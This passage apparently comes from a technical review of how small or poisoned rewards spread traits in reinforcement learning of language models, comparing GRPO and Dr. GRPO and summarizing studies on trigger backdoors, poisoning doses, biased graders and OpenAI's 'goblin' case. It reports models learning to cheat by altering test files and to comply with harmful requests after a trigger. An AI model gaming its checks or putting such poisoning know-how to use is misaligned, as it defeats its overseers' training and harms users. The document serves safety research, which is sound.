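The hidden word spread fastest when the main task was too hard or already solved. Prime Intellect explains that the visible score accounts for most of the differences in reward between responses while it can still improve, but the hidden word accounts for nearly all of them once the score is flat. The same thing happens in a group where every response is correct.

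Only part of this carries over to a bonus for correct work. The fastest run depended on rewarding the word in texts that failed the task, where a bonus $b$ would be zero. The relevant runs are the two saturated ones, which were 7 and 11 steps faster than the run with all rules averaged. But the two runs with an improvable score differed by 19 steps. The effect of saturation is plausible and fits the theory, but its size is uncertain because there was only one run per setting.

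Adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, also helped the word spread. The rule lowered the best visible score the model could reach, and once that score leveled off, the hidden reward was the main thing left to gain. An instruction not to write about metals had a similar effect, moving the 50% point from step 64 to step 41 in the 1B model and from step 66 to step 53 in a 3B model. Telling the models that they could optimize for any scoring pattern moved the 1B model's 50% point up to step 51 but kept the 3B model below 50% for all 100 steps. These opposite effects suggest that chance considerably affects these timings.

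### Triggers that rewarded wrong answers

Egashira and colleagues studied more triggers, with larger rewards. Their verifier gave full marks to any answer that contained a chosen phrase, right or wrong. To explain why some phrases ruined the model and others did not, they defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage each would get from an exact verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be right more often than other responses to the same question. It measures, before training, whether $q_T$ is above or below $q_N$.

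The researchers sampled 10,240 answers to decimal sums from an untrained model and collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the answers. Dropping phrases with symbols left 149. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four of the phrases illustrate the range of outcomes.

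| Phrase | Starting rate | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"To the result" and "add the first" appear in sound working, so the model used them more and kept most of its arithmetic ability. "Reason step by" came from responses that repeated the instructions, and the model ended up repeating the instructions endlessly. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was half as common. The model stopped using it before the reward could make it a habit, and training continued almost normally.

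Gupta and Joshi summarize the result by saying that damage tracks a trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its starting frequency. Egashira and colleagues name these two factors but don't fit a product, and the four examples don't follow one. "To the result" has the largest product in absolute value but did far less damage than "reason step by". The sign of the conditional advantage determines what kind of behavior spreads, and the starting frequency helps determine whether it spreads.

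These triggers turned wrong answers into full rewards, so the collapses are weak evidence about a bonus on correct work, which a model that only repeats its instructions never earns. The risk is also greatest on different problems. In the judge experiments of Lyu and colleagues, an accepted worthless answer had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones, because few other responses to hard problems earned anything. A bonus for correct answers gives the largest advantage on easy problems, where responses otherwise earn the same reward.

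The break-even point can shift during a run, as it did with the "python" trigger that worked only half the time. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy, so a 50% chance of a free point was at first better than honest arithmetic. The models still didn't exploit the trigger, probably because their arithmetic improved before its use had spread. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen at first headed toward collapse, then began to recover around step 100 and finished below normal.

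Two further results concern habits that accuracy does not reveal. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule never applied and the run looked normal. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier on one step in ten, most runs that had stalled recovered nearly all their accuracy, but the models generally kept using the trigger, having learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A bonus would encourage a similar outcome, although the reward in these runs was a full point rather than a small bonus.

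### Rewards that changed little

Faulty rewards do not always make the behavior they reward more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 Python problems from MBPP, a standard collection with only about three tests per problem. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang compared training on the original tests with training on about a hundred tests per problem, using GRPO with groups of eight and no drift penalty.

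With the thin tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set. If training favored these programs, their share should have grown. Over 400 steps it stayed flat in two model families and fell slightly in a third. Zhang then ran two of the families for 800 steps, with the criteria for growth fixed in advance, and again found none. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the experiment could have detected a rise of about half a percentage point per 100 steps. For Llama 3.2 1B, it would have missed a rise of four percentage points over the whole run about 63% of the time.

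The main reason is that the wrong programs had no bonus. A wrong program that passes and a right one that passes both earn 1, so training favors neither over the other when a group contains both. On this point the study is consistent with the theory that a behavior doesn't grow without a reward gap.

In 12–14% of the groups where anything passed, every passing program was a false positive, so wrong code received all of the positive advantage. Yet wrong code did not become more common among rewarded programs. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another. A mistake specific to one problem gives the model little to reuse on the next, whereas a comment style or a favorite library can be reused on any problem. The result is therefore weak evidence against the spread of a general trait, but it shows that repeated reward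 alone is not enough to make a behavior more common.

The judge biases that Wang and colleagues injected are a more direct test because the feature did earn extra reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. In two of the eight settings, the model never exploited the half-point bonus. One bonus was for phrases of blessing in the instruction-following tasks, and the other was for a rigid layout in the health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these too rarely and would have needed a much longer run. If so, half a point was not large enough to make up for the lack of examples.

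In the other six settings, exploitation became visible after 68 to 478 steps. The delay depended on whether good responses already tended to have the rewarded feature. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when good responses show the feature more often than poor ones. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 and took 478 and 460 steps. The rewarded words and the friendly tone had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 and took 68 to 116. This is a milder form of the break-even condition, in which the bonus was large enough to lead to exploitation eventually, but exploitation took longer when the feature was associated with poor responses.

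Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus, which few studies have done.

| Bonus | Steps until visible, rewarded words in health answers | Steps until visible, layout in instruction tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 262 |

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the time by a factor of 1.9 for the words and 1.2 for the layout, compared with the factor of 3.3 expected if time were inversely proportional to the bonus. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses at every bonus size. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the layout, which the model managed in only 66% of attempts even when asked for it. Dividing by the standard deviation probably also contributes by weakening the effect of the bonus, as in GDPO's weight sweep.

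### A condition from linear decision problems

A related question is when an attacker can redirect a learner at all by changing its rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact theoretical answer for linear Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. In these models, rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear functions of a fixed set of features. The attacker watches each step and may alter the reward, and the paper measures an attack by the sum of all its alterations.

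The theorem uses $\epsilon^*$, the largest margin by which altered rewards can make the attacker's chosen action better than every alternative in every state that the chosen behavior reaches. The alterations must be linear in the features, stay within a fixed bound and leave the reward of the chosen actions unchanged. If $\epsilon^*$ is above zero, the attacker can redirect any learner that approaches the best policy over time, and the amount of alteration needed per episode becomes negligible. If it is zero or negative, the attacker can redirect some standard learners only if the total alteration grows in proportion to the length of training.

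When the reward is linear in an action's features, a larger budget for small reward changes may not make the target action the best one. Suppose that, in a one-step problem, the target's features are exactly the average of two other actions' features. Its reward is then the average of their rewards, so it can never exceed both, whatever weights the reward uses.

For a language model, the comparable requirement is that it can distinguish responses with the trait from those without it and adjust the two separately. A specific word or library easily meets this requirement, but a subtler trait might not. The theorem gives no minimum bonus, because any positive gap is enough if training lasts long enough. The learners it covers have guarantees that GRPO on a limited number of samples lacks. Giving a bonus to every correct response with the trait is also a different kind of attack, since the total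 reward added grows as training continues.

### The smallest bonus known to work

None of these published experiments establishes a minimum bonus size. Wang and colleagues tested values down to 0.3, and GDPO's lowest weight was 0.25. The prediction reward in Wang's household-chores experiments was smaller, at most 1% of the reward for success, but it caused harm in groups where every attempt failed. Prime Intellect's hidden reward could have been small or large.

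The calculations suggest that the minimum bonus depends mostly on the algorithm. Under standard GRPO, once a policy solves most of its tasks, normalization largely removes the differences in size among bonuses that a person would be likely to write into a reward function. Whether the trait spreads then depends on its starting rate and the length of the run.

Without the division, training time usually limits the effect of a small bonus more than chance does. At a success rate of 90% and a trait rate of 10%, a bonus of 0.01 stands out from chance within about 12,000 rollouts, or 24 updates of 512, but the trait's rate may have hardly changed by then. If Prime Intellect's runs followed the GRPO equation, their learning speed $h$ was about 0.6. At that speed, a trait with a bonus of 0.01 and a starting rate of 1% would need about 18,000 updates to reach 50% under Dr. GRPO. Prime Intellect also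 used a learning rate 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, so many other runs could be even slower.

These estimates rest on the two-response model, and Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training as the largest gap in the field. A simple experiment, not yet run, would give a bonus only to correct answers, reduce it step by step from 0.1 to 0.001, and track the trait rate over several runs, with and without division by the standard deviation. Until someone runs it, the claim that a bonus of 0.01 can establish a habit under GRPO remains a prediction, though a well-supported one. The claim that the same bonus is harmless under Dr. GRPO is also a prediction.

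## Judging how many environments must pay the bonus

The estimates so far assume that every task gives the bonus. Most runs mix tasks from many environments, and the environment with flawed or poisoned scoring may supply only a few, so $f$, the poisoned share of tasks, may be small. How much a small share weakens the effect depends on whether the model learns the trait as one habit for all tasks or only for some.

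### One habit for all tasks

Suppose a single number $z$, the log-odds of the trait, controls it on every task. Tasks that pay the bonus push $z$ upward with a lead of $D$. On the other tasks the trait earns nothing extra, and if it doesn't affect correctness, their pushes average out to zero. Then

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h\,f\,D\,p(1-p),$$

so the average push is $f$ times what it would be if every task paid, and growth takes $1/f$ times as long. The table assumes a bonus of 0.01, a starting rate of 1%, groups of eight and a policy that solves every task. It uses a learning speed $h$ of 0.6, the rough value that fitted Prime Intellect's runs.

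| Poisoned share $f$ | Updates until the trait reaches 50%, GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73 | 18,000 |
| 10% | 730 | 180,000 |
| 1% | 7,300 | 1,800,000 |

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the effect of a small bonus but can't make up for a small share of environments giving it. All rollouts in a group attempt the same task, so either all of them can earn the bonus or none can. If the environment is clean and every rollout is correct, every advantage is zero, and dividing doesn't change that. Under GRPO, a bonus ten times smaller would hardly change the table, but a share ten times smaller makes growth take ten times as long. Even so, growth here is faster under GRPO with a share of 1% than under Dr. GRPO with a share of 100%.

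When fewer tasks give the bonus, there are also fewer groups to learn from. In the earlier run of 12,800 groups, a policy that solved 90% of attempts and showed the trait in 1% of them produced 426 informative all-correct groups when every task gave the bonus. It would produce 43 if 10% of tasks gave the bonus and 4 if 1% did. Forty-three is close to the roughly 50 groups that gave the puzzle models even odds under GRPO with the division, and 4 is far below that.

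Filters can raise the effective share of tasks that pay the bonus. Suppose a policy solves 99% of attempts and shows the trait in 10% of them. Out of 1,000 groups, about 77 mix right and wrong answers. If 1% of tasks pay the bonus, about 5 more groups have unequal rewards only because some attempts show the trait. A filter that keeps only groups with unequal rewards leaves these 82, and the bonus alone makes the rewards unequal in 6% of them. If 10% of tasks pay the bonus, that figure rises to 40%. Software that refills the batch with such groups also increases how often each update reinforces the trait, by about twelve times when 1% of tasks pay the bonus and about eight times when 10% do.

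Traits that sometimes break a program do much worse when only a small share of environments give the bonus, because they can lose points on any task but earn the bonus on only a few. The next table shows the accuracy that responses with the trait need for the trait to grow. It extends the earlier break-even calculation, which assumes that other responses are correct 80% of the time and that one rollout in eight shows the trait.

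| Poisoned share $f$ | Accuracy needed, GRPO | Accuracy needed, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 79.2% |
| 10% | 78% | 79.92% |
| 1% | 79.8% | 79.99% |

When 1% of environments give the bonus, even GRPO reinforces only traits that lower accuracy by less than about a fifth of a point. A comment style could easily meet that condition, but a preference for a library that occasionally fails to install probably could not.

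Two other limits tighten when nothing rescales the rewards. The first comes from luck, because clean tasks still contribute luck at full strength while the bonus's steady push shrinks in proportion to $f$, the share of environments that have the bonus. The number of rollouts at which the bonus matches luck therefore grows as $1/f^2$. At a success rate of 90% and a trait rate of 10%, that number is 12,000 when every environment has the bonus, 1.2 million when 10% do, and 120 million when 1% do.

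The penalty for drifting from the starting model also applies to every task, so the odds of a shared habit can grow by at most a factor of $e^{fb/\beta}$. With $b=0.01$ and $\beta=0.001$, that factor is 22,000 when every task gives the bonus, 2.7 when 10% do and 1.1 when 1% do. At 1%, a habit that starts at a rate of 1% can rise only to about 1.1%.

### A habit confined to some tasks

The model may be able to tell environments apart by their prompt templates, programming languages or tools. It can then learn the trait for one environment and leave its behavior elsewhere almost unchanged. Let $z_P$ be the log-odds of the trait on tasks that pay the bonus, $p_P$ the trait rate there, and $z_C$ the log-odds on clean tasks. If a fraction $\kappa$ of each push carries over from the first to the second, then

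$$\frac{dz_P}{dt}=h\,f\,D\,p_P(1-p_P),\qquad \frac{dz_C}{dt}=\kappa\,\frac{dz_P}{dt}.$$

With $\kappa=1$ this is the shared habit, and with $\kappa=0$ the trait does not spread beyond the poisoned tasks. It takes equally long to spread on those tasks in both cases. If the trait starts at 1% everywhere and rises to 99% on the poisoned tasks, it reaches 50% on the clean tasks when $\kappa$ is 0.5 and 9% when $\kappa$ is 0.25. When $\kappa$ is zero and $f$ is 1%, the trait rate over all tasks rises only from 1% to 2%, so someone looking at a chart of the overall average could easily miss a habit that had become nearly universal in one environment.

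The drift penalty also limits a local habit less than a shared one. When the habit is local, the penalty and the bonus both act only on the poisoned tasks, so $f$ no longer affects the limit. With the same $b$ and $\beta$ as before, a trait that would stop at 1.1% as a shared habit can exceed 99% on the tasks that reward it. A penalty therefore favors local learning wherever the model can distinguish the tasks.

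In real cases, trained behavior has sometimes spread to new situations and sometimes stayed confined. The puzzle models used their new action on rules for which they had never tried it, and the creature words in OpenAI's models spread beyond the personality whose reward had favored them. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how clean data can instead confine a trait, though in fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples and earns no rewards.

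In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer in German, always for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German, although earlier work had found that a model can pick up traits from unrelated text written by a copy of itself. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. The resulting model answered general questions in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

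Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the same task with the same name, so the data don't show which of the two goes with the German. Training tends to make small adjustments and to attach the trait to the task. Ordinary lists without the name rule out the task as the cue for German, leaving the name. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when none or all were.

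A minimum number of examples was still necessary. In a related experiment, Gemma-3-4b wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in 77% of its answers to Michael after training on 600 examples with outdated bird names and 20,000 with current names. With only 100 outdated names and the same total number of examples, it did so in 7.7% of its answers to him.

In a training run with a bonus, the prompt template of the poisoned environment could serve the same role as the name. Adding similar environments that give no bonus might then help the model learn where the trait is rewarded. This is an inference from imitation to rewards, so the size of the effect may differ. Still, it suggests that a low trait rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the trait has disappeared.

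### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. The main evidence for the number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard amount. The others, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that. At the standard amount, the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

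The researchers mixed into the text 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how improbable the generated text is, and counted a rise above 50 as noticeable damage.

No model reliably learned the behavior from 100 documents, but models of every size did from 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, the effect appears after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and 100 to 125 in the two largest, so larger models may need slightly fewer.

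In further experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a behavior closer to an ordinary trait, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behavior. In fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

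These models learned by imitation, and each poisoned example showed the complete behavior. A reinforcement-learning task can reinforce the trait only when the policy happens to sample it, so 250 documents don't translate directly into 250 tasks. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that follows pretraining, and clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behavior, such as writing insecure code.

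### Evidence that the share matters

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the opposite in fine-tuning, where doubling the number of poisoned examples brought no gain when their share of the data stayed the same. The researchers used these examples to covertly steer Gemma-3 toward Catholicism and measured how often it brought the subject up. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

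Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, also argue that the share matters, using a task in which a model can cheat. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle as a program file and a test file. It can solve the puzzle or alter the files so that the test passes anyway. The reward depends only on the test, while the researchers separately check the arithmetic.

They first fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then trained them with GRPO. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat. With it, the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated before, rose from almost zero at the start of GRPO to 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate still stayed near zero. The cheating also carried over to ordinary coding problems.

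About 190 demonstrations were thus enough to start the habit in some models. They made up a small share of the fine-tuning data, but every task in the later reinforcement learning rewarded cheating. In the growth equations, the demonstrations raised the starting rate $p$, and GRPO then increased the rate from there with $f$ at 100%. A trainer who finds few flawed examples in one stage therefore also needs to know what the next stage rewards.

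Khalifa and colleagues tried to separate the effect of share from that of count by fine-tuning three smaller models on sets of 2,000 attempts, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating. Larger shares led to earlier cheating, but the count also rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400 cheating attempts. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) has the same problem. Its attacks on reasoning data succeeded 0% of the time with clean data and over 80% of the time when 2% of the data was poisoned.

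Comparing the Countdown-Code experiments is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on 15,599 examples that included about 190 cheating attempts, but about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that included 100. Fewer cheating attempts had a larger effect when they made up a larger share of the data. But the larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, and a model that has learned to solve the puzzles gains less from cheating.

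The share of corrupted data clearly matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction $\epsilon$ of pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, $C\epsilon^a$. They prove that a smooth training objective would normally give $a=2$, so a share ten times smaller would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time.

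These findings are easier to reconcile if one considers that clean data dilute a behavior much more when they include examples of an alternative to it. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the trigger appears only in poisoned examples, so more clean text gives the model little evidence about what should follow it. In Countdown-Code, each honest solution shows the model another way to handle the same kind of task. Clean text also counteracts corrupted text, because both affect how the model predicts ordinary language.

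### Adding sound environments

Clean environments have little systematic effect on a harmless trait such as commenting. Groups in which every answer is correct have no effect, and in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers, comments are rewarded or penalized only by chance. Neither teaches the model to stop commenting, so a bonus should behave more like the triggered backdoors than like general damage. The exceptions are traits that reduce accuracy and runs with a substantial drift penalty.

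The effect of adding sound environments depends on whether the run gets longer. If the number of updates is fixed, doubling the number of tasks halves both the share and the number of poisoned groups, so the trait develops more slowly. If the trainer also doubles the length of the run to cover the new tasks, the number of poisoned groups stays the same, and so does their total push on a shared habit. For example, 1,000 poisoned groups exert the same total push in a run of 10,000 groups as in one of 100,000, apart from changes in the learning rate. But the longer run accumulates about three times as much random drift from its clean groups, so its result is less predictable.

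A sound environment would oppose the trait directly only if it gave the trait a lower reward. Under Dr. GRPO, if the model had one commenting habit across both kinds of environment, an equal number of tasks that deducted 0.01 for comments would cancel the bonus. A model that could tell the environments apart might instead learn to comment only in the one that gives the bonus.

### Two hundred prompts under GRPO

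The reinforcement-learning result closest to the 250-document study comes from Guo and colleagues, who implanted a triggered behavior by adding 200 prompts to ordinary training sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks. The poisoned prompts made up between 1.5% and 2.4% of the data. They trained five models with standard GRPO for five epochs (passes through the data), sampling eight rollouts per prompt.

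The dose was 200 prompts repeated over five epochs, or 1,000 groups and 8,000 rollouts. The mathematics run contained about 41,000 groups in total. If its batch size of 256 is measured in prompts, each update included about six poisoned groups.

Guo and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests with the trigger present, and counted a success if at least one of eight answers was harmful. The success rate ranged from 9% to 25% across models before training, and from 60% to 76% after training on the mixed data. Training on clean data alone left it almost unchanged. These rates are higher than the share of individual answers that were harmful, because one harmful answer in eight counted as a success.

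The clean data did not dilute the effect. Guo and colleagues also trained each model on the 200 prompts alone, and in 14 of 15 comparisons the mixed data gave a slightly higher success rate. The differences were at most four points, so they are weak evidence that clean data helped. But they are consistent with the researchers' separate finding that results stayed similar across dataset sizes when the number of poisoned prompts was constant.

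The behavior was also confined to its trigger. Without the trigger, the safety score of Qwen2.5-3B fell by only 1.5 points. With it, the behavior had a success rate of 82% on types of harmful task that the training prompts had not covered. A backdoor trained into the same model by imitating 200 examples reached only 39% on those tasks. Reinforcement learning thus produced a habit that depended on the trigger but generalized across harmful tasks when the trigger was present, which a single value of $\kappa$ cannot describe.

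These numbers do not apply to a small bonus, because the whole reward on a poisoned prompt depended on the harmful behavior. A response earned nothing if it refused and the full reward if it complied and solved the attached problem. With a bonus of 0.01, a response without the trait would still earn 1.00.

The same dose would also produce far fewer useful groups. Suppose a trait starts at 1% and earns a bonus of 0.01 in 1,000 groups. About 33 of these groups are all correct and informative if the policy solves 90% of attempts, but only about one is if it solves 60%. A dose that was more than enough to implant Guo and colleagues' behavior might therefore fail to establish a comment style, even under GRPO.

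### A biased grader

*Insider Training*, a 2025 study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the research program LASR Labs, varied the share of poisoned prompts. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B with GRPO on 500 prompts and rewarded short, coherent answers. Another grader added up to one point for praising a target, either turkeys or the United Kingdom, and subtracted up to one for criticizing it. The researchers replaced between 12.5% and 100% of the prompts with ones that encouraged the model to discuss the target.

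The effect grew with the share of poisoned prompts. The untrained model chose the target in about 20% of questions that compared it with an alternative, and the researchers counted 40% as success. The GRPO attack reached this threshold with 25% of prompts poisoned, while an attack through imitation needed 75%. By step 120, however, the reward-trained model named the target as its favorite more often only when the target was turkeys, not when it was the United Kingdom.

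At a share of 25%, the run had processed about 960 poisoned groups by that step, if its stated batch size counts prompts. The similarity to Guo and colleagues' 1,000 is probably a coincidence. The dataset always contained 500 prompts, so count and share rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The share also means something different here. The biased grader scored every answer, including answers to clean prompts, so nearly all tasks offered the bonus. But clean prompts seldom led the model to mention turkeys, and the poisoned prompts mainly raised the trait rate. Draganov and colleagues similarly argue that the grader's influence depends on how many prompts allow the model to mention the target.

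Random variation was also large. When the researchers removed a random tenth of the prompts, which should have made little difference, the preference for the United Kingdom fell about as much as it did after targeted filtering. They conclude that chance in the training runs may explain some of the apparent success of their defenses. Chance may also explain small differences between shares. The main finding is that rewarding an unrelated preference as much as the main task can change a model's answers to other questions when a quarter of the prompts elicit that preference.

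### From preference labels to environments

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning for language models corrupted the reward models' training data, which records people's choices between pairs of responses. Rando and Tramèr showed that someone could implant a trigger for harmful answers by reversing some of these choices. An attack called RLHFPoison altered preferences to make models write longer responses, an early example of rewarding a stylistic trait.

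Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared how much poisoned data such attacks need. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a reward model, reversing 2% of the pairs was enough for a 100% success rate on Qwen3-1.7B. With PPO and a reward model, reversing 5% had almost no effect on its own.

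Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in earlier fine-tuning, or about 22 examples, had almost no effect after clean preference training. When 1% of the preference pairs in DPO were also reversed, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. In larger models, the PPO attack also worked once the earlier fine-tuning data contained poisoned examples. As in Countdown-Code, a small share of bad examples in one stage mattered because a later stage rewarded the same behavior.

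Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments, describing it as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction" because a rule-based verifier replaces the preference labels an attacker would corrupt. This is correct for preference labels, but an attacker can still corrupt the tasks or the verifier, which often come from third parties too. Guo and colleagues successfully attacked GRPO training by changing only the tasks, and Draganov and colleagues did so by changing both the tasks and the grader.

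Replacing a reward model with a program may even make a small bonus more reliable. The program adds exactly 0.01 every time, while a reward model is trained on a limited number of noisy preference labels and may fail to learn such a small difference.

### The missing experiment

The table sets the doses beside the reward differences.

| Study | Dose | Reward difference | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
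| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, at most 0.0035% of tokens | None; imitation | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger at every model size |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 2% of preference pairs | None; reversed labels | DPO | 100% success after a trigger |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 1.2% of demonstrations, then every task | Full reward | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 96% cheating in one model, almost none in another |
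| Guo and colleagues | 200 prompts, about 2% of tasks | Full reward | GRPO | 60–76% success after a trigger |
| Draganov and colleagues | 25% of prompts | Up to 1 point either way | GRPO | Target chosen in over 40% of comparisons, up from 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | Every task | 0.5 | GRPO | Feature exploited in six of eight settings |
| No published run found | 1–10% of tasks | 0.01, for correct answers only | GRPO or Dr. GRPO | Unknown |

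Almost no experiments have yet tested a small bonus given in a small share of environments. Wang's household-chores experiments used the most similar bonus size, but they gave the bonus on every task. Guo and colleagues tested the most similar share, but their reward difference was a hundred times larger than a bonus of 0.01. For a small bonus at a small share, the shared-habit model predicts that the trait will rarely spread under Dr. GRPO, but that it can spread under standard GRPO in a long run on tasks that the policy already solves almost every time.

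## A production case: creature words in OpenAI's models

A reward used to train OpenAI's commercial models favored a trait that nobody had chosen, unlike in the experiments described so far, where researchers chose the trait they rewarded. The habit lasted through several releases before the company traced its cause.

### From complaints to a cause

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

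The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select. Each personality placed a set of instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

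A prompt that asks for playfulness explains some of this. But mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training as well. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, the company compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might lead to both more goblins and higher scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

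### What the 76.2% measures

This percentage counts datasets, so it measures how widely the reward favored creature words but not by how much. An extra 0.001 for creature words in those datasets would produce the same figure as an extra half point. OpenAI does not state the size of the difference in any dataset, including the 23.8% where it was zero or negative.

The number of datasets is missing too. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with a positive difference in 16. If the reward had no preference and each dataset were a coin toss, at least 16 of 21 would come out positive about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI noticed this reward because it stood out from others, and among 20 rewards with no preference, at least one would do this well nearly a quarter of the time. Goblins were also concentrated in Nerdy answers, which independently points to the same reward and makes chance an unlikely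 explanation.

The audit can't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or the style around it. Goblin metaphors probably appear in answers that are playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. The difference hardly affects the word's growth at first, because the update reinforces everything in a high-scoring response.

### Spread to prompts that paid no bonus

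The personality reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared during training with and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, a rate of 0.01% without it would have risen to about 0.03%. For a rare trait, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal changes in log-odds, so $\kappa$, the fraction of each push that carries over, was close to 1. The puzzle models showed a similar carry-over to rules on which they had never tried the new action.

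Figures for the released models show a less even increase across personalities. Learn AI Repeat's *ChatGPT Goblins*, a newsletter article, lists changes in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and its figures appear to come from one of OpenAI's charts. Mentions rose by 3,881% (about 40-fold) under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's training curves, because the two releases differ by more than one training run and users give different tasks to different personalities. But if the figures are right, they suggest that the even spread in training accounts for only part of what users saw.

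Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used goblins to study when a habit learned under one prompt stays confined to it. They fine-tuned small models, without any reward, on answers that all mentioned a goblin. After training under persona prompts, a model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of its answers under those prompts and 0.4% of its answers under others. One of the persona prompts repeated the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt too. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts, appearing in 39.4% of answers under them in Qwen3-4B and 50.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

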